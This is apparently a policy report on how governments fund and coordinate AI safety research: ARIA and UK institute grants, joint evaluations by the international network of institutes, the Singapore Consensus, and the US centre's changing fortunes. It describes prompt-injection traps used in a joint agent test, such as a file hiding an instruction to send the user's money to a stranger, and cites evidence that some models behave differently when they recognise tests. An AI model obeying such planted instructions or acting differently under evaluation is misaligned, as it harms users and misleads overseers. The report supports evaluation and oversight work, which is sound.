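ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which has nearly £50 million, combines a plan with a continuous open call. It aims to let AI agents negotiate and work together securely on people's behalf. *ARIA Scaling Trust* describes three tracks, of which one is the Arena, a platform for competitions that test AI agents, and the other two fund open-source tools and basic theory. ARIA began with seven tool projects and two theory teams, whose topics include models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. New teams can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter, partly to fill gaps that existing projects have revealed. Grants range from £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. This should make the programme easier to adjust than Safeguarded AI was, though much of it concerns security between agents rather than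 whether any one agent is aligned.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition to build AI systems that find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. Teams chose their own methods, and dozens took part over two years. The seven semifinal winners received $2 million each, according to The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung in the United States and South Korea, won overall, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports that four of the systems were already free for anyone to use when DARPA announced the result. A competition suits this problem because judges can check whether a system has fixed a known weakness.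 It would be much harder to run one for alignment because nobody has a comparable way to score the entries.

### When to use a directed programme

A directed programme works better than an open call when the parts of a project are worth little on their own. If 22 theory teams could each propose whatever they liked, it would be hard to get them to contribute to one set of languages. The funder also needs a director who understands the whole plan and has the power to change it. Dalrymple could stop the machine learning grant because, as director, Dalrymple's job was to make the plan succeed, and ARIA's executives let the decision stand. A panel choosing the best applications might well have awarded the money.

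An open call is the better choice when nobody knows which plan is right. It also spreads the risk of a bad forecast. Dalrymple underestimated the pace of AI progress, and this disrupted two of the programme's three technical areas. The same mistake would probably have affected only some of The Alignment Project's 60 grants, which cover many different problems. An open call also depends less on any one person staying in the job.

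Open calls suit alignment as a whole better than directed programmes do, because researchers disagree about which approach will work. But a funder can use both methods, starting with an open call and then commissioning teams for important problems that attracted no good proposals. Some parts of alignment may already be ready for a directed programme. The UK institute's safety case sketch for debate is close to a programme thesis, and the institute could commission a team for each of the sketch's four claims. The programme would need a director, though, and two of the strongest candidates, Irving and Pfau, have left the institute.

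## Dividing the research between countries

No government can pay for every promising line of safety research, but each can use whatever the others publish. Governments can all study the same problems, each take different ones, or pool their money in a single programme. So far they have cooperated a good deal on testing models and much less on foundational research.

### Repeating, specialising and pooling

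Even in a field with so few researchers, repeating another country's work can be useful because a second team can find mistakes that the first one missed. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on a standard set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belong, reported that the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test but only 89.9 percent in Singapore's, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. Its first result had made the model's error rate look more than two and a half times as high as it was, and a team working alone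 might not have noticed the mistake.

Countries can test the same model and get different results without any of them making a mistake. On a set of reading questions, some of which had no answer, one model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions it was given. A government that saw only one of these scores wouldn't know how much the score depended on the testers' effort.

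Specialisation costs less and lets each country use its strengths, such as fluency in a language. It is risky for foundational research, because a safety argument fails if any essential part is missing. Suppose five countries each take one part of an argument, and each has a 90 percent chance of funding its part to the end. The chance that all five parts are completed is 59 percent. If two countries work on each part, the chance that every part keeps at least one funder rises to 95 percent, at twice the cost.

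Canada and Australia pooled resources with the UK by backing The Alignment Project, but this made them dependent on the UK institute that hosts it. When the institute dropped its plan for a second funding round in 2026, its partners lost that round too.

Countries might sensibly pool money for theory, because the best person for a problem could live anywhere, and repeat the work behind the results that matter most. Those would include any theorem that a safety case depends on, since researchers have already had to correct a theorem about debate.

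Secrecy limits all of these arrangements. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what testers should and should not share among the questions that the network's members had not yet settled. The Canadian institute has since proposed that testers be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding test questions also keeps them out of models' training data, where they would spoil the test.

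Countries can't repeat a test they haven't seen, so a government that wants its own evidence about weapons risks needs its own specialists, even if an ally has already done the same work. Foundational research is easier to divide because researchers can usually publish a proof about debate, or an experiment on a small model, without helping an attacker.

### The international network of institutes

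Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members first met in San Francisco that November. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten still belonged in mid-2026, and China has never been a member.

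The launch came with more than $11 million for research. SIIA, an American trade association, reported that the money came from the United States, South Korea, Australia and philanthropic organisations. ANSI's *US launches international AI safety network with global partners* (2024) puts the American share at $3.8 million, which was meant partly to help poorer countries develop and use AI responsibly. The total was about £8 million, less than a third of The Alignment Project's fund.

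The money was mainly for work on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* set out priorities for members to consider in their own planning, which they hoped would also attract other funders. This work is the closest the network has come to a joint research programme, since it had a subject, an agenda and some money, but methods for detecting fake images do little to make future AI systems controllable.

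In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025) pointed out in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that other bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names. These included the British and American institutes, and the American one had also received a new mandate.

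The new name describes the network's work more accurately than the old one. In early 2026 its members agreed on eight principles for testing, including that testers should report how uncertain their results are and give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent testers. They plan to work on AI agents next. Foundational researchers can use better measurements to find out whether a safety method works, but the network doesn't divide the search for such methods among its members.

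### The joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint exercises: the 2024 pilot, a February 2025 test of safety in different languages, and a July 2025 test of AI agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise.

Nine members, all but the United States, took part in the agent exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so the report doesn't name the models tested.

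For the Singapore-led part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Two AI agents attempted the tasks with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent might have to work out which of several contacts with the same name should receive a message. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful tasks, finish the harmless ones without falling for the trap, and ask for clarification if needed.

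The better agent passed 46 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. The other averaged 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35 percent. In the previous exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, some pass rates reached about 99 percent. Agents seem harder to make safe than chatbots, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

These pass rates also partly measure capability. On some harmless tasks, agents failed if they couldn't use their tools properly, and in English they failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent could therefore score higher without being any safer, a problem Ren and colleagues found in many safety benchmarks. With only 156 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 46 percent also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages may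 be due to chance.

The exercise also tested whether AI models can replace people as judges. Two models judged every attempt, and people at the institutes judged the attempts separately. One model disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The AI judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for starting, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

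People also disagreed with each other about whether it is acceptable to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. In doubtful cases, some gave a verdict and others marked the task as impossible to assess. The figures above therefore probably overstate how often the AI judges were wrong. Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree on the ambiguous tasks before testing begins. That would make results easier to compare, but it might also hide differences between countries over what counts as harm.

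For the hacking part, the British, EU and Australian institutes divided the work by running the same two benchmarks under different conditions. Two open-weight models each attempted all 119 tasks ten times. Most of the conditions hardly affected the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce and read brought almost no extra successes, and attempts beyond the fifth at a task did little to reduce uncertainty. An institute could therefore make half as many attempts in similar tests. Any one of the three institutes would have taken much longer to try so many variations alone.

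Adan and colleagues ask who controlled the three exercises. In each, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, translated material and helped with the analysis, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, and Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth can't fully explain who ran the models. The records don't show whether the two institutes chose their roles. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the work to lead.

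The existing arrangement makes sense as a way to finish a test quickly, because Singapore already had the software and Kenya had people who speak Kiswahili. But it does little to create more institutes that can check a result themselves, which is one of the main reasons to do the same work in several countries.

### Agreeing on priorities

Governments could also coordinate without joint projects if they agreed on which problems need work. The most ambitious attempt at such an agreement is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society in 11 countries attended.

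A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on more than a dozen earlier papers and agendas, including those of the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone at the meeting could comment, and the organisers revised the draft several times to keep what most participants could accept. It divides the research into three groups:

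- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers methods for stating what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it does so. Most of the foundational research that the UK institute and ARIA have funded belongs here.
- **Control** covers ways to monitor systems in use and intervene when something goes wrong.

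*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list after a second meeting, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It made societal resilience, previously part of control, a fourth group because growing misuse had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also put more emphasis on open-weight models and on how to check AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems.

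The International AI Safety Report, unlike the Consensus, doesn't set a research agenda. It summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 29 national governments back it. The two documents can complement each other. For example, the 2026 edition of the report covers evidence that some models recognise tests and behave differently during them. The 2026 Consensus cites this evidence and calls for tests with fewer clues that they are tests.

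### Has either document changed what anyone funds?

There is little public evidence that the Singapore Consensus has influenced what national institutes fund. The UK institute opened The Alignment Project three months after the first Singapore meeting, but it took many of the project's research problems from its own safety arguments. The institute may instead have influenced the Consensus, since its agenda was one of the sources. In their 2026 update, Bengio and colleagues still find that investment in AI capabilities outpaces safety efforts, and they say only that they "hope this consensus can inform research funding".

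The way the organisers drafted the Consensus probably limits its effect on budgets. Nobody loses anything when a topic is added to a list, so a hundred people can agree on a long one. Cutting topics would be harder, but a funder with limited money has to do it. Every funder can also find its existing programme somewhere in a list that covers most of the field. The 2026 version helps a little by matching research topics to areas of policy, such as child safety and biological security, so that officials can find the relevant ones. It would help more if it estimated how much money each topic already receives, because governments could then see which topics to take on.

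The International AI Safety Report could affect funding indirectly, by persuading finance ministries that a risk is real, though this influence would be hard to trace.

### What Asian and European bodies contribute

The published record mostly concerns testing, so it may understate these bodies' foundational research. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, names Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of the language exercise.

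| Country or body | Main contributions to shared work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the language tests and the main fraud and data-leak tests; hosts the Consensus meetings | Adan and colleagues; Seah and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues |
| Japan | Helped lead the language exercise; checked the judgements on English agent tasks | International Network of AI Safety Institutes; Seah and colleagues |
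| South Korea | Tested how model size and randomness affect safety scores; helped fund work on synthetic content | Seah and colleagues; SIIA |
| EU AI Office | Ran hacking tests with Britain and Australia | Seah and colleagues |
| France | Tried a different set of instructions for AI judges | Seah and colleagues |
| China | Belongs to no joint testing group in the table; helps write the Consensus | Song and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues |

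Singapore contributes the most relative to its size. It has its own testing software, and because it has good relations with both the United States and China, it can host meetings that would be awkward elsewhere.

South Korea's work comes closest to answering a general research question. Its institute repeated the agent tasks five times with each of several open-weight models of different sizes. Larger models were generally safer, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. The institute couldn't tell whether this was a real effect or a mistake by the AI judge. Varying how random the models' answers were made no significant difference.

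The EU AI Office has a more practical reason to take part, because it has to enforce the AI Act and needs tests that companies will find hard to dispute.

### Work between China and the West

Chinese researchers have become more prominent in the Singapore Consensus. Two of the eight people on the 2025 planning committee were from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2026, five of the 14 members of the steering committee were from Chinese organisations, including Zhou Bowen, who proposed the AI-45° Law. The contributors that year included people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British, Japanese, South Korean and EU institutes. No one was listed as affiliated with the US centre in either year.

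Institutes can also use published research from other countries without any agreement. About a fifth of the tasks in the network's agent exercise came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public benchmark co-authored by Minlie Huang of Tsinghua University in China, although China took no part in the exercise.

This is far from joint research. The 2025 contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and agreeing that a problem matters doesn't commit anyone to share unpublished results. Song and colleagues argue that competitors can still cooperate where safety knowledge gives little advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share information about aviation safety. The comparison works well for a proof that anyone can use to make a model more honest, but less well for hacking tests, because a detailed account of what a model can break into would also help an attacker.

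Chinese and Western institutes could start with experiments on open-weight models. Either side can download these models and repeat the other's experiments, so neither has to reveal secrets or trust the other's testers. They could agree on their methods in advance. If their results still differed, they could compare code to find out why, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024. The comparison would also show whether the two sides disagree about how models behave or only about how to measure it.

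### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. In September 2026 Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relates. The Prime Minister's Office gave more detail on 30 November. The proposed Manchester Compact would have four "guardrails":

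- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first of these is largely an unsolved research problem, as the UK institute had told Burnham the day before. Governments can't promise to control AI systems until somebody works out how, although they can promise not to release systems they can't control. To take the first guardrail seriously, the compact's members would therefore need to pay for research, but the announcement mentions no joint fund. If ten members each gave £5 million a year, they could fund nearly two rounds a year the size of The Alignment Project's first.

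The other guardrails could help researchers indirectly. Reporting incidents promptly would give them more real failures to study, which are hard to produce in a laboratory. Independent checks would require more countries to have capable testers, and Burnham has offered the UK institute's expertise to other governments. This could help countries without their own institute, but it would give the UK institute's senior staff more work.

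The G20 includes China, India and the United States, so a compact there could reach further than one among the network's members. But Singapore and Kenya aren't in the G20, and Singapore has done more of the joint testing than almost any other country. The compact would need to involve such countries, for instance by giving the technical work to the network.

Britain may also struggle to act as a neutral mediator, because it relies on American companies for access to frontier models, and the White House interrupted that access in September. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder how far Britain could go against American wishes.

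G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, they will be about ten times as long by then. Countries that want to share the research needn't wait for the summit. If a joint second round of The Alignment Project opened in January and took as long as the first, it could announce its awards before the leaders meet.

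## Keeping research going when a government changes its priorities

It can take years to learn whether a foundational research project has worked, and a new minister or president may change priorities in that time. In 2025, the American and British governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's institute then expanded its foundational research, at least for a year. The US centre kept testing models, but by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had largely stopped publishing.

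### From safety institute to standards centre

The first changes affected the US institute's research consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that worked with it on testing and safety methods. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent the members a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

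In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that renamed the institute but left its responsibilities largely the same. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, found this somewhat contradictory, since the centre was still supposed to ensure that AI met national security standards.

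MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, expected the institute's core mission to continue under the new name. This was roughly right for testing, but the rest of the agenda changed. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include some foundational research, but none of the five is mainly about making future systems controllable.

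### What the AI Action Plan called for

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it is about building AI faster, but one short section deals with problems close to alignment. It notes that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and recommends that DARPA work with the centre and the National Science Foundation to lead a research programme on interpretability, control, and robustness against attack. The plan also recommends a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, but it allocates no money to either project.

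The centre's other tasks in the plan were closer to its existing work. IFP, a think tank, lists them as bringing expertise on frontier AI into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the field, and using the findings to shape international standards. IFP argues that the centre lacks the resources to do all this properly.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The slides link the increase to the Action Plan and list what it would pay for, including tests for hacking and for chemical and biological threats, and studies of Chinese models. They mention "collaborative research" but not interpretability or control. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 percent.

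The administration requested $3.96 billion for the National Science Foundation, 55 percent less than the year before. The foundation would concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum technology and a few other priorities, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. It would also close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. AI research might therefore do better than most subjects, but the closure would hurt fields such as economics and cognitive science, where the UK institute looks for newcomers to alignment. The House bill would give the foundation $7 billion and doesn't address the closure. The Senate bill would give it $8.83 billion, and its accompanying report rejects the closure. These figures don't separate out money for the joint programme with DARPA.

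### The US centre in 2026

Congress gave the centre "up to" $10 million for 2026, which sets a maximum but no minimum (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). NIST's slides put the budget at $11 million and IFP puts it at $15 million, perhaps because they count different things. At $10 million, or about £7.5 million, the budget would be an eighth of the UK institute's.

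The centre also lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns took over in April, and the administration forced Burns out four days later over ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department said Fall's appointment was meant to be temporary and it expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still filling in. If ties to an AI company rule people out, the centre will struggle to find a director, because most people who know frontier models well have worked with the companies that make them. When Ian Hogarth faced a similar conflict in Britain, he sold a stake in Anthropic and kept his post.

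On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking ability. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible", and praised the centre's work on security weaknesses in Chinese models from DeepSeek.

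NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists at least one more published report, an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre did not need an American company's permission to publish it. However, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress began asking why.

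The page's title shows the centre's latest name. In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) reports from NASA that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered agencies to adopt it. The centre probably changed its name again for this reason.

The centre is also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials will work under the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought it could bring the centre more influence and money. A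 $10 million budget pays for about 30 researchers at the £250,000 each assumed earlier, so losing three senior people would be a serious loss.

Most of this happened more than a year after Trump took office. An institute therefore needs protection against a sitting government that changes its priorities as well as against a new government.

### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Scrutiny may increase first, because committee chairs can call hearings and demand documents, including unpublished test results. The top Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees NIST has already proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

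New laws will take longer. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January has to be reintroduced. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law. In August, the FRONTIER Act was waiting for a committee to consider it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that a Democrat wanted to add provisions on containing AI systems. The president can veto either bill, so Democrats will probably need Republican votes or something to trade.

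Funding is the more immediate problem, because Congress hasn't agreed on budgets for 2027 and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December.

### How "safety" became "security" in Britain

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 to emphasise risks to national security. The government's announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

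Kyle's assurance is hard to reconcile with dropping a topic, but foundational research benefited from the change. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a trade association's summary of the agenda published that May, lists alignment and control as one of three main areas. The Alignment Project opened that July. The word "security" may even have helped, because an AI system that escapes human control is much easier to describe as a security threat than biased hiring software is.

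The UK institute's foundational research suffered its main setbacks in 2026, when the alignment team's leaders left and the second round of The Alignment Project didn't happen. Neither seems to have much to do with the new name. Judging by these two cases, a name change is weak evidence of what will happen to the research.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Testing, voluntary standards and help for American industry | Serious risks, with alignment and control as a main area |
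| Money | About £7.5 million in 2026 | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| People | No permanent head since July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, but few senior alignment researchers |
| Publications | Largely stopped in mid-2026 | Continuing, though some results stay confidential |

### A basis in law

The UK institute is part of a government department, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. The House bill would make the US centre harder to abolish, because a later president would need Congress to repeal the law.

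The bill would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still has to provide the money in a separate bill each year. Even if Congress provided the full amount, the six-year total would be about £90 million, equal to a year and a half of the UK institute's planned budget.

Setting the centre's budget and staffing limits in law reduces flexibility, because lawmakers have to guess what it will need. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre can hire, then withdrew that amendment too. If the cap turns out to be too low, lawmakers will have to pass a new law before the centre can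 hire more.

Securing an institute in law can also require political concessions. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a larger draft that would put the centre into law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. Someone who wants a secure institute might reasonably think this concession too great.

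A law that only requires an institute to exist would not have prevented most of the US centre's troubles in 2026. The president could still leave the top job empty or keep the results secret. A stronger law would require the institute to publish its findings within a set time unless an official gives a written security reason, and would let a congressional committee see any findings that are withheld.

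### Longer budgets

The UK institute has a four-year budget, so it can plan four-year projects. The US centre gets its money one year at a time, and often late. Suppose it spends at its old rate of $11 million a year for the first ten weeks of the 2027 budget year, and Congress then grants the full $28 million. It would have about $26 million left for the other 42 weeks and would have to spend almost three times as fast as before. It could buy computing power that quickly, but it couldn't hire good researchers fast enough.

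A multi-year budget does not guarantee funding, because a government can reopen it. Britain did this in October 2026 to add £120 million, and a later chancellor could do the same to make cuts. A multi-year budget also relies on forecasts that go out of date. Britain set its budget before most of the evidence in the directors' letter of November 2026 existed. Ministers could set a minimum for several years and decide each year whether to add to it, which would keep the research going and let them use newer estimates of the risk.

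### Grants already committed

Money that an institute has promised to outside researchers is harder to take back than money it hasn't yet committed. The first 60 Alignment Project grants went ahead even though the team that ran the fund lost its leaders. University researchers can also usually publish without asking a minister, whereas the US centre's own staff depend on the White House.

Longer grants protect research better against a change of government. Suppose an institute spends £10 million a year on grants. If they all last one year and a new government stops making awards, the research ends within a year. If they last three years and a third begin each year, the existing grants still pay for £6.7 million of research in the first year after the stop and £3.3 million in the second. However, with three-year grants the institute can redirect only a third of its money each year, which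 is slow for AI safety. ARIA abandoned an £18 million grant because models had improved so quickly. Three-year grants probably suit theory better than experiments on current models.

Funding commitments can also fail. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 existing grants in 2025. Stand Up for Science Foundation also describes growing concern in Congress that agencies delay money, redirect it or don't spend it. A contract that requires notice of cancellation and payment for work under way would help, but would also make stopping a failing project more expensive for the institute.

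### An arm's-length host

A government can put research in a body that ministers don't run. Canada uses CIFAR for this, and Britain has ARIA, which Parliament set up in 2022. Ministers can't dissolve ARIA in its first ten years, but that doesn't protect its work on AI safety, which ARIA itself chose to move towards cyber security. Such a body can also lose its independence. In its plans for 2027, the US Senate expresses alarm at the dismissal of the entire National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation.

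Distance from government also has disadvantages. Irving valued the UK institute partly for its direct contact with ministers and security agencies, and companies may be less willing to give an outside body their unreleased models. Such contact and access matter much more for testing than for theoretical work such as a proof about debate. A government could therefore keep testing in a department and fund theory at an outside host. The two groups would then learn less from each other, which would be a real loss when a test produces an unexpected result, as the one with Mythos 5 did.

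### Support across parties

Support from more than one party matters because a new government with enough votes can remove the other protections. The UK institute began under the Conservatives, and Labour has since renamed it and promised it more money. In the United States, the House committee approved the centre's bill unanimously, and Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Congress had also rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work for 2026, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary.

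This support didn't keep the US centre publishing, and it puts pressure on institutes to work on topics that every party likes. Budd argues for the centre largely on the basis of American competitiveness and the weaknesses of Chinese models. An institute that wants to keep such allies has a reason to do more work on those subjects and less on topics that divide the parties, such as bias.

Foundational research is less divisive than research on bias, but few politicians have a reason to defend it. The UK institute presents loss of control as a security risk, which seems sensible provided that it also explains why research on future systems counts as security work. Otherwise, a minister who cares about security could fulfil the institute's mandate by funding only tests.

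## Checking results and revising the agenda as AI advances

Even research with secure funding can lose its value, because AI may change a great deal between a funder's call for proposals and the results. The UK institute took 205 days to get from opening The Alignment Project to announcing its first awards. According to Kinniment and colleagues, AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over t months, they therefore grow by a factor of

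2^(t / 3.6)

At that rate, the longest time horizon would double about 1.9 times in 205 days, a 3.7-fold rise. If it were 27 hours when a similar call opened, it would be about 99 hours on the day of the awards, before any of the research had begun.

The time horizon would rise another tenfold during a one-year project, the fund's default length. By the end of the project, it would have grown 37-fold since the launch, from 27 hours to about 1,000, or roughly six months of full-time work. The table compares this timetable with others, including the ten weeks in which the institute promised to decide on applications to its smaller Challenge Fund.

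| Time to decide | Length of project | Growth in time horizon by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 205 days | Six months | 12-fold |
| 205 days | One year | 37-fold |
| 205 days | Two years | 370-fold |
| Ten weeks | Six months | 5-fold |
| Ten weeks | One year | 16-fold |

These figures assume that the trend continues at a steady rate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent change either way would turn the 37-fold rise into a rise of between 27-fold and 55-fold. The time horizons were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 1,000 hours could then be between about 430 and 2,300.

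The trend may also speed up. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI is already speeding up its own development, and that naively extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, a one-year grant awarded today would finish too late to help. However, METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, and models seem to be improving more slowly at work that needs judgement.

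### Which results go out of date

Tests of a single model go out of date fastest. The percentages in Arcadia Impact's midtraining experiment, for example, apply to the models and training methods it used, but other researchers can repeat the experiment on newer ones. A funder can keep such work useful for longer by requiring teams to publish code that makes the test easy to repeat.

General methods last longer, though they can stop working as models improve. It can also be too early to test them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that today's models can keep up an adversarial argument for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. An experiment on AI debate could therefore succeed or fail now for reasons that won't apply to later models.

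A correct theorem can become irrelevant as AI systems change. Bergemann and colleagues' theorem on how much freedom to give an AI system will hold for any system that fits their assumptions. If companies start building systems that don't fit, it will be of little use to them.

Some research also becomes much cheaper if a funder waits. ARIA cancelled its machine learning grant for this reason. If AI will soon be able to do a year-long project in a week, it makes sense to pay people to do something else, unless other researchers need the result now. Irving thinks people should concentrate on finding good definitions and let models work out conjectures, look for proofs and run numerical experiments. But researchers develop judgement partly by doing routine work, so a funder that leaves all of it to AI may end up with fewer people who can choose the definitions.

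### Ways to fund research faster

Deciding on applications faster saves time without shortening anyone's research. If The Alignment Project had decided in ten weeks, it would have saved 135 days. But faster decisions mean less scrutiny and less help for applicants, especially those new to the field, who probably need help most.

Smaller grants can finish sooner, but they take more staff time for the same amount of money. The fund's £27 million could pay for 60 grants of £450,000 or 270 grants of £100,000. If each grant takes ten working days to assess and manage, the smaller grants would need about 12 full-time staff for a year, and the larger ones about three. At the cost assumed earlier, £100,000 pays for a researcher for less than five months, which is enough time to test an idea but may not be enough to prove a difficult theorem.

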